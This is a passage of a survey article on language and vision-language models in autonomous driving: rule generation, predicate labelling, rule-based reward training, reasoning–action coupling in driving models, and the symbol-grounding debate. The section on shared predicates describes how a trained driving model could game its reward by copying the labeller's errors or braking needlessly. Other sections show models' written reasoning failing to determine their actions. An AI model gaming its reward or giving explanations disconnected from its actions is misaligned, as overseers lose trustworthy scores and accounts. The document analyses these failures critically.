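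This method would suit traffic rules well. Suppose one model writes the example rule as it stands and another writes a version whose pedestrian part applies only at marked crossings. The solver would find that the two versions differ when the light is not red, there is no marked crossing, and someone is crossing or waiting. A lawyer can answer a question about that case much more easily than review two formulas.

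An autonomous car must also identify which laws apply to the scene it is in. According to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), language models often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss relevant ones. Tying the model's reasoning to a structured catalogue of traffic scenarios improved the matching of laws to scenes by 29.1%. It also improved the accuracy of the derived requirements by 36.9% for things a car must do and 38.2% for things it must not do. The test used Chinese law and 5,897 scenarios.

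### Writing rules while the car drives

Wei and AbdAlmageed use a language model to write new rules for each scene. Given the facts about nearby objects, Qwen3 writes three to six suggestions in the logic language of the solver Clingo. Each suggestion contains an action, a target speed and a reason. The model must choose from nine actions, such as `yield` and `nudge_left`, and six speeds, such as `creep`, all of which people defined in advance.

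Clingo combines the suggestions with fixed safety rules and resolves conflicts by priority. Emergencies come first, then precautions, then legal compliance and efficiency. If one suggestion is to maintain normal speed for efficiency and another is to yield to a pedestrian as a precaution, the car yields.

On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, the system's planned paths collided with other road users in 0.07% of time steps, compared with 0.09% for MomAD, the planner it builds on. On a subset with many turns, the system's rate was 0.07% and MomAD's was 0.32%. In live simulation, the system completed 21.8% of 220 routes, about eight more than MomAD, which completed 18.1%.

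Wei and AbdAlmageed did not measure whether the language model's suggestions were correct, so these results don't show how good its rules are. The system returns suggestions that contain formatting errors or contradictions to the model, but a well-formed suggestion to creep past a waiting pedestrian could pass this check. The experiments also did not compare the model's rules with a fixed set of hand-written rules. Adding the logic to MomAD without the new vehicle-motion model brought the planned paths closer to those of human drivers, but raised the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.11%. The rate fell to 0.08% only when both were added.

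Qwen3 is also slow, taking about a second per frame compared with about 2.5 milliseconds for Clingo. In the live simulation, Clingo therefore made a decision ten times a second while the language model updated its suggested rules every 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres between updates. If a pedestrian appears just after an update, the suggested rules may not cover pedestrians, so the car has to rely on the fixed safety rules.

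### Writing programs that describe scenes

Language models can also write the scene descriptions used for testing. In *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn California crash reports into programs in Scenic, a language for defining simulated scenes. Where a report leaves a detail uncertain, the program gives it a probability distribution.

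*From Road to Code* presents Road2Code, which starts from sensor recordings instead. A tracker estimates the positions of nearby vehicles, and conversion code turns their movements into text such as "drive forward" at a given speed for half a second. A language model then writes the Scenic program. The language model never receives the video, so symbol grounding still depends entirely on the tracker and the conversion code.

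The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 pairs of descriptions and programs. A larger model, GPT-4o, supplied explanations of how each description led to its program. They then ran the generated programs in CARLA and compared the resulting images with the originals. On a standard measure of how accurately the vehicles' bounding boxes match, the model scored 0.73 out of 1 when trained with the explanations and 0.02 without them. Visual similarity, tested on only eight simulated scenes, rose from 0.81 to 0.85 out of 1.

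Road2Code extracts only vehicles, so the Scenic program would omit a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in the recording. An engineer could add the pedestrian, since Scenic programs are easy to edit, but would first have to notice the omission.

### Asking a model what is in the image

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains three main ways VLMs can label predicates. The first scores how closely an image matches a phrase such as "a pedestrian waiting to cross", and this score still needs a threshold. The second uses a detector that accepts any phrase and draws a box around whatever matches it. The third asks the model a yes-or-no question.

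The quality of these labels varies enormously. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared VLM labels with expert annotations on three sets of images. The best model for each set achieved the following:

| Images | Best model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grounding DINO | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Faces | LLaVA | Above 67% | Above 67% |
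| Simple 3D shapes | CLIP | Just above 30% | Just above 30% |

The shapes are the simplest of the three kinds of image but had the worst labels, so an engineer can't assume that a predicate that is easy for a person is also easy for a VLM. On the birds, LLaVA had a precision of 92% but a recall of about 66%. If a model had those figures for `pedestrian_waiting`, few of its detections would be wrong, but it would miss about one in three waiting pedestrians.

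Measurements on driving predicates seem to be rare. Chouai and colleagues provide an indirect one. They wrote code that computes predicates from the exact positions, maps and signal states in two driving datasets, and it agreed closely with human annotators, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.93. They then tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a VLM with about 7 billion parameters, on questions about driving scenes, with and without these predicates:

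| Type of question | Accuracy with images only | Accuracy with images and predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 53.2% | 71.5% |
| Assessing the situation | 76.2% | 86.1% |
| Recommending an action | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| Weather and lighting | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The last row barely changed because the vocabulary contained nothing about weather. In the first row, the model got nearly half of the traffic-light questions wrong when it had to rely on the images. That is a poor result for a model that might supply half of the example rule, although its error rate on `red_light` could be different, since the questions may have asked for more than the colour.

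Part of the difficulty is working out which traffic light applies to the car. Chouai and colleagues use separate predicates for the state of a traffic light, the lane it controls and whether it applies to an approaching car. Their code can look up the controlled lane in a map, while a VLM has to infer it from the image.

Saz and colleagues show that avoiding collisions can depend on which facts reach the rules. They simulated cars that share observations over a connection with limited capacity. When the cars sent the facts most relevant to the traffic rules, all ten test scenarios ended without a collision. When the cars selected facts without regard to relevance, under the same rules and capacity, there were 16 collisions, with at least one in every scenario. The experiment deliberately excluded perception errors, but a VLM that fails to report a pedestrian also leaves the rules without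 a fact they need.

### Training a driving model on a VLM's predicates

Dagda and colleagues (2026) put a VLM's predicates to work in training. Their driving model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B, receives a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and a navigation instruction. It outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. A second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fills in the predicates and does not change during training. PyReason then determines which of three Highway Code checks apply:

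- **Speed:** the car must stay below the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance:** the gap must be at least a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road condition and vehicle type.
- **Giving way:** the car must begin to slow down for pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, including pedestrians waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into.

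After imitating the automated expert driver on about 20,000 images, the model entered a second stage, in which it tried four slightly different actions for each image. A simple model of vehicle motion predicted the result of each action, and the checker scored it. The reward was

R = (average score of the checks that apply) + 0.05 × (share of them passed) − (squared difference from the expert's action)

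If two checks apply and the action passes both, the first two terms add up to 1.05. If it passes only one, the scores of 1 and −1 cancel out, leaving 0.025. Training then makes actions with above-average rewards more likely.

The rise in the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6% combines very different results for the three checks, converted here from the published scores:

| Check | After imitation | After rule feedback (best version) |
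|---|---|---|
| Speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |

The improvement in giving way is the most impressive result, but it probably rests on few images. The first model failed every giving-way check and still passed 92.9% of checks overall, so giving-way checks made up at most 7.1% of the total. If the overall rate counts each applicable check once and the speed check always applies, the other scores put their share at about 1%, or roughly 50 of the 3,600 test images. A model that fails 5% of the time would pass 50 independent checks in a row about 8% of the time, and neighbouring frames from one drive are far from independent.

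It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the giving-way check itself. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model three times, leaving a different check out of the reward each time. Without the giving-way check, the violation rate for giving way was 6.1%. It was still 5.4% without the speed check and 4.4% without the distance check, although the giving-way check was part of the reward in both runs. If these are percentages of the images to which the check applied, the model learned to give way most of the time without being rewarded for it.

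This may be because a car can pass all three checks by driving more slowly. Only the comparison with the expert discourages needless stops. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, while two other versions trained with the same rules braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. The second stage also brought the model much closer to the expert, reducing its average throttle error from 47% to 19%. Dagda and colleagues did not test a version trained further on the expert's actions without any rules, so it is difficult to tell how much of the effect came from the rules and how much from more imitation.

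### When the same predicates set the reward and the score

The same predicates determine the reward in training and the pass rate in the test. Suppose 100 test images show someone waiting to cross and the VLM reports that person in 80 of them. The giving-way check does not apply to the other 20, so those images affect neither the reward nor the score. A car that brakes for the person in the 80 reported cases but drives past in the other 20 has a pass rate of 100%.

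False reports can cause correct driving to fail the check. If the VLM mislabels a postbox as a waiting pedestrian, the car passes only by braking for it. If the VLM makes this mistake regularly, the driving model can learn to make it too, which will raise its score. The mistake may also appear in the driving model's explanations, because the texts used to train them also draw on the VLM's output.

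Comparing the VLM's predicates with CARLA's own records could have revealed such errors. Dagda and colleagues note that the simulator provides the true road conditions, nearby vehicles and distances to vulnerable road users, but they do not report making this comparison. The 97.6% therefore measures how well the car obeys the rules in the scenes as the VLM described them.

The paper describes the driving data as covering clear and rainy weather, yet it reports that the first model passed only 43.6% of speed checks on icy roads, and all of them after rule feedback. The data may have included icy scenes that the description leaves out, or the VLM may have labelled some wet, shiny roads as icy. The instructions allowed only one surface label per image, so a wet road labelled "icy" would not have counted as wet.

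In that case, the checker applied the speed limit for ice to cars driving in the rain. The expert's speed may have been reasonable for a wet road and still counted as a violation, and rule feedback then taught the model to slow down for ice when the road was only wet. Dagda and colleagues instead blame the expert. It may well have driven too fast on ice, since its description mentions reactions to red lights and obstacles ahead but not to the weather. This explanation would fit real ice and mislabelled rain equally well, so the score cannot distinguish them. Comparing each "icy" label with the simulator's weather settings would show whether the label was correct.

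### Has the work disappeared or moved?

None of the main systems above gives all three steps to a model:

| System | Vocabulary | Computing predicates | Rules or programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagda and colleagues | People | VLM | People |
| Wei and AbdAlmageed | People | Perception network and code | Language model, with fixed safety rules |
| Zin and colleagues | People, with additions by a language model | Not included | Language model |
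| Amrollahi and colleagues | People and a language model | Not included | Language model |
| Chouai and colleagues | People | Hand-written code, from exact data | Not included |
| *From Road to Code* | People | Tracker and code | Language model |

The case that models remove the bottleneck is strongest for rare predicates. An engineer who needs `funeral_procession` can add a sentence to a VLM's prompt and test it the same day, without collecting training images. She can change the prompt again if the car moves to a country with different rules. A VLM that does not train on action labels also avoids the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe. It may still confuse pedestrians with red lights for other reasons, but its training does not reward that confusion.

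The first argument that VLMs only move the interface work concerns definitions. The earlier formula for `pedestrian_waiting` required someone to be within 1.5 metres of the kerb and almost still for a second. A prompt can include the same words, but nothing guarantees that the VLM measures 1.5 metres. Dagda and colleagues also give their VLM one image at a time, and a single image can't show whether a person has been standing still. The model has to infer this from the person's posture, and its threshold for "waiting" is somewhere in its weights, where an engineer can't read or adjust it.

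It therefore seems sensible to give a VLM only the predicates that are hard to define numerically, such as whether someone intends to cross, and to keep using code for distances and speeds. Dagda and colleagues partly do this by taking the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead from measurements instead of the VLM.

Checking the model's output takes the most work. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a VLM recognises about 95% of waiting pedestrians, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. She needs about 460 independent images of people who are waiting. If 2% of images show someone waiting, she has to annotate about 23,000 random images to find that many. Using the VLM itself to pick out likely examples would leave out the pedestrians it fails to recognise, so a different detector or a simulator would be a better source.

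This check still takes less work than annotating a training set for every predicate, and *Concepts Worth Having* proposes using a small number of human annotations to improve a VLM's labels as well as to test them. But the engineer has to repeat the check whenever she replaces the VLM, and probably whenever she rewords the prompt, because a sentence added to handle funeral processions may also change the model's answers about pedestrians.

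## Driving models that go from camera to action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the car's recent speeds and positions, and a route instruction, and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. It learns from recorded drives which features of the images matter, so engineers don't choose a vocabulary for it or write code to compute predicates. Many VLAs also write a short piece of reasoning before the path, for example that someone is waiting to cross, so the car should stop.

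The words in this reasoning resemble predicates, but no rule engine connects them to the action. The model may therefore describe the scene wrongly or take an action that doesn't follow from its description. For example, when a woman is waiting at the kerb, it may write that the road is clear and drive on, or write that she is waiting and still drive on.

A model's written reasoning can affect its path in different ways, depending on the design. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs. AutoVLA generates movements from a fixed list the way a language model generates words, so its reasoning is part of the text it continues. In Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a language model writes one sentence, and a second network uses the language model's output to generate a path.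 ORION gives its planner a list of numbers from the language model instead of the text. All four designs let the reasoning influence the path, but none ensures that it does.

### Do the words match the scene?

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, a test that asks VLMs about driving images. They ran 12 models on clean images, on images corrupted in 15 ways (such as fog or a failed camera), and on completely black ones. One set of questions asked how a particular road user was moving and offered three answers, so guessing would score about 33%:

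| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did as well without a picture as with one. The questions specified which camera showed the object and where it was in the image, so the models could guess from these clues. GPT-4o's score of 59% is therefore no evidence that it used the pictures, though it may have. The larger Qwen2-VL scored lower without pictures, which is more reassuring because a model that can't see the object shouldn't be able to answer.

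Most models scored lower on corrupted images when the question mentioned the corruption, partly because some of them then answered that they could not tell. Answering this way lowers the score but is safer in a car. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) connects the problem to methods that let a model abstain when its prediction is unreliable.

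The DriveBench models are now old, and most were not built for driving. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen and Mammen, 2026) tested five newer models, including Alpamayo-1.5, and found that the effect of degraded images varied with the model, the dataset and the camera arrangement. The DriveBench figures therefore can't replace a test of the model a car uses.

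Manalu and colleagues ran a more direct test on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They took the object cited in each model's reasoning as a reason for its action, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera image with an editing program that also removes shadows and reflections. People checked the results and discarded pairs in which traces of the object remained. When the models ran again on the edited images, across 425 cases, their new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present.

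This is good evidence that the model's mention of a truck depends on the truck in the image. But the test covers only objects that the model mentioned and that the researchers could find in the image. It therefore provides little evidence about misses, such as when the model never mentions the woman at the kerb, or false alarms, such as when it mentions a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Does the path follow from the words?

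Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of the same VLM to drive, each with some of its information removed. They used about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a set of recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example, given the true state of the scene and the human driver's path. All but one version also received a text description of the car's speed, recent positions and route.

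The scores below are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows its own plans while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text description and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
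| Images and text description | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Text description only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

The version without images drove as well as the version with all the inputs. Most cars keep moving as they were over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent movement. A benchmark on which a model without images scores 92 can't show whether a model detects pedestrians. Training on such data also does little to teach a model to detect them.

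Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path also changed direction, but in every sample they inspected, the reasoning still correctly supported the original direction.

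They also measured attention, meaning how strongly the network weights each part of the input when it generates the path. In the final layer, images received 1.8% of the attention, the written reasoning 19.4% and the text description 27.0%. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The replaced decisions are much better evidence for this than the attention figures, which don't support it on their own. The reasoning's 19.4% is a substantial share, and in the earlier layers it received more attention than the description.

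Further training with rewards for accurate positions and speeds did not restore the link, which is unsurprising because the model could earn those rewards without using its reasoning. The closed-loop score fell slightly, to 91.74.

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of models that other groups had already trained. In one kind of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In another, they deleted the text. They measured the average distance between the old path and the new one, then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, because any change of wording can shift the path a little. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras:

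| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.005 m | 3.28 m |

The first two models drove scenes from one dataset, and the other two drove scenes from another. Unlike the cars trained by Song and colleagues, all four models clearly depend on their cameras. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision did, so the presence of some text mattered more than its content. By contrast, a contradictory sentence pushed Alpamayo-1.5's path off course, but removing the sentence left the path practically the same. That suggests the sentence usually doesn't determine the path.

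Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect, 0.64 metres, is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nudging right instead of left around a truck may move the car by only a metre or two. A model that fully followed every rewritten sentence could therefore still score well below 100% of the camera effect.

It can also be desirable for a change in the written reasoning to have little effect on the action. If someone changes the reasoning to "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, a good driving model should ignore the sentence. But then the sentence isn't the reason for the action, so an investigator can't rely on it after a crash. If the sentence did control the car, an error in it would be as dangerous as a wrong predicate.

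The last experiment compared the direction given in each model's unedited text with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) for AutoVLA and in 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5, the latter about the rate expected by chance.

Agreement between words and path is weak evidence about whether one depends on the other, and editing the words is the better test. The agreement figures seem to contradict the editing results, in which AutoVLA hardly responds to a changed decision. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either causing the other. Alpamayo's low figure may partly reflect the measurement. If the road bends left by several metres, a car that nudges half a metre to the right still ends up to the left of where it started.

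### Neuro-Symbolic Drive: learning from a planner's own record

Most VLAs learn to write reasoning from explanations that people or other models produced after the drive. Such an explanation can be plausible without being the reason for the action. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead took the explanations from rule-based planners, which choose a path by applying explicit rules. They recorded what each planner computed as it chose a path, and trained a VLA to write this record, called a decision trace, followed by the path.

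They used three planners:

- **IDM** adjusts the car's speed to the gap ahead.
- **IDM-MOBIL** adds rules for changing lanes, which take account of the braking that a lane change forces on others.
- **PDM-Closed** generates several candidate paths, removes the unsafe ones, scores the rest and picks the best.

None of the three planners was best in every situation, so Gao and colleagues scored them in simulation on 59 types of situation and normally used the best one for each type. They kept only drives in which the car finished without colliding or leaving the road.

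The raw traces contain counters, temporary values and names that differ between planners. A conversion program reduces them to four items: the scene, the active constraint, the candidates considered and the decision. In one example, the car approaches a red light at 4.3 m/s. The trace starts with the light 11.6 metres away and a required gap of 12.9 metres, so the car brakes gently. The trace then records the distance, required gap and deceleration every half second until the car has stopped 1.1 metres from the light.

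The words in this example match the path exactly. By the path's last entry, the car has travelled 10.52 metres. Subtracting this from 11.6 leaves 1.08 metres, which appears in the trace as 1.1. A human explanation such as "slowing for the red light" would fit many paths.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on examples from 520 nuPlan scenarios, with 30% of the scenarios held out for validation and testing. One version learned only the path, a second learned the path and a concise trace, and a third learned the path and a detailed trace that also explains each step in sentences. Displacement error is the average distance between the model's path and the planner's over three seconds. The miss rate is the share of paths whose error exceeds a set limit.

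| Training | Error, 3 cameras | Misses, 3 cameras | Error, 8 cameras | Misses, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise trace | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed trace | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

Detailed traces reduced the error by 45% and the miss rate by 23% with three cameras, and by 52% and 41% with eight. The concise trace achieved most of this improvement with less than half the text. The choice of planner mattered even more. With three cameras, a model trained only on IDM-MOBIL had an error of 3.60 metres and a miss rate of 30%, because that planner handles turns and junctions badly.

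Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction", which is true of the training examples because one computation produced both the trace and the path. The trained network could still learn to produce each from the images separately. The tie is more plausible here than in other VLAs, because the trace works out speeds and distances that the network needs for the path. Editing the trace would test this. If the path depends on the trace, changing the distance to the light from 11.6 to 20 metres should make the car stop later. The experiments included neither this test nor a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation that writing more text allows.

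The traces do even less to connect the words to the scene. The planner received the light's colour and distance as data, while the network has to estimate them from pixels. Gao and colleagues measured errors in the path but not in the trace, so it is unknown how often the model writes "red light" when the light is green. This would be easy to check against the simulator's records.

Some of the training text may teach the model to guess. The red-light trace includes a count of 37 objects within detection range, but the three-camera version has views only ahead and to the front left and right. If some of those objects were behind the car, the model was trained to output a count that it couldn't have worked out from its camera images.

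The planners also handled the traffic-light half of the example rule much better than the pedestrian half. On a combined score for safety, comfort and progress, with a maximum of 1, the best score was 0.98 for stopping at a traffic light with no vehicle in front and 0.53 for waiting while a pedestrian crosses. Because the score also covers comfort and progress, 0.53 doesn't necessarily mean dangerous driving. But a model that copies these planners perfectly will have the same weakness with pedestrians, even though it gives a clear explanation for each decision.

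All the tests compared the model's path with the planner's in simulation, and the model never controlled a car. The result supports using decision traces as training material, but it doesn't yet show that the model drives more safely or that its explanations are true.

### Checks beside the model

Gao and colleagues write that driverless fleets already use rule-based planners specialised for different types of situation, but they name no developer as the source. Waymo instead relies on a few large learned models with explicit object outputs, alongside a separate checking layer.

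A check on the path itself can block a car from running a red light whatever reasoning the model has written, so the weak link between the model's words and its path matters less. The check still depends on accurate detection of the objects in the scene. Suppose the model misses one waiting pedestrian in 1,000. If the checking layer detected pedestrians separately, with the same miss rate and independent errors, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. If it relied on the model's own list of objects, it would miss every pedestrian the model missed, and the rate would stay at one in 1,000.

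### Do the words refer to anything?

Harnad's question was whether symbols can mean anything to the system itself. Philosophers have revived it for language models, which process vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols with arbitrary shapes. The argument that these models inherit his problem runs roughly as follows:

1. A representation has meaning of its own only if something connects it to the thing it represents, and not just to other representations.
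2. A language model learns only how words occur together.
3. Patterns among words don't connect any word to a thing.
4. Therefore, its output has meaning only for the people who read it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that supports the third premise. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to send replies. The replies may make sense to the castaways, but the octopus does not know what a coconut is.

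A camera makes the second premise false, but it isn't obvious that this gives the network's representations meaning. Images also reach the network as numbers, so a model trained on captioned pictures could be learning only which numbers occur together. Mollo and Millière raise the same difficulty for Harnad's own solution, since tying words to sensory representations doesn't explain how those representations connect to the world.

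They nevertheless think that some models escape the problem. Their 2026 summary gives the argument in this form:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because this information helped the system succeed.
2. Text carries information about the world, because people who live in the world produced it.
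3. Fine-tuning for accuracy selects states that help a model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
4. Therefore, some internal states of fine-tuned models refer to things in the world.

Mollo and Millière defend the second premise by pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned of it from others. The first premise allows for error, since a state that training selected to indicate pedestrians misrepresents the scene when it responds to a postbox. Mollo and Millière don't claim that such models understand anything or have minds.

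On this account, reference depends on whether training selected a model's states for the information they carry, so a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mollo and Millière find recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) for robots especially interesting because training these models links perception, action and success.

One objection is that the first premise makes the condition for reference too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak notes in a comment on the summary that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller to guide successful behaviour. By that standard, cruise control would refer to the car's speed. A defender could accept this, since referring to speed doesn't require understanding it, but the conclusion then seems less impressive.

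Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reject the conclusion altogether:

1. People connect words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it, and being answerable to others for what they assert.
2. A language model does none of this. It receives text and produces text, which people then interpret.
3. If its internal states track anything in the world, they do so only because the authors of the training text had already made the connection.
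4. Therefore, the model circumvents the grounding problem by using the solution that people supply, and doesn't solve it even in part.

They also call an output sound if every proposition in it is one that a well-informed person would draw from reliable sources. This definition suits an encyclopedia better than driving, because a sound output can leave out a fact the car needs. For example, if the light is green and a woman is waiting to cross, the output "the light is green" is sound, although it doesn't mention the woman, for whom the car should stop.

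Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

Evidence from driving bears most directly on the second premise of Floridi and colleagues. When Manalu and colleagues erased a truck from the images, it also disappeared from the model's reasoning. The reasoning depends on what the camera records, without anyone first describing the scene to the model. Floridi and colleagues accept that a system could partly solve the problem by forming its own connections to the world, and they mention robots and image-processing models as candidates. They object that the experience of such systems consists of processing digital representations of sensor data. This objection seems weak without a further argument, because a human brain also receives signals from its sensors and not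 the truck itself. They could more plausibly reply that the model still got the *word* "truck" from people.

The experiments by Song and colleagues are relevant to the selection condition in Mollo and Millière's first premise. The cars in these experiments drove equally well without images, so training gave little reason to select states that carry visual information about pedestrians for use in planning. It did select for information about the car's own speed and position. If Mollo and Millière are right, such a model may have states that refer to its speed but no states used in planning that refer to the woman at the kerb. This fits their warning that a model with a camera still needs the right training history.

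Driving experiments cannot settle whether meaning requires being answerable to others, or whether a connection that began with other people's words can count as the model's own. The two sides could accept all the same measurements and still disagree, because they disagree about what meaning is.

Even if philosophers agreed that a network's states can refer to things in the world, a predicate could still refer to something other than what its name describes. Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. The earlier network, for example, sets `red_light` to true for both red lights and pedestrians. Training selected that state because it indicates a reason to stop, so on their account it may well refer to reasons to stop rather than to red lights.
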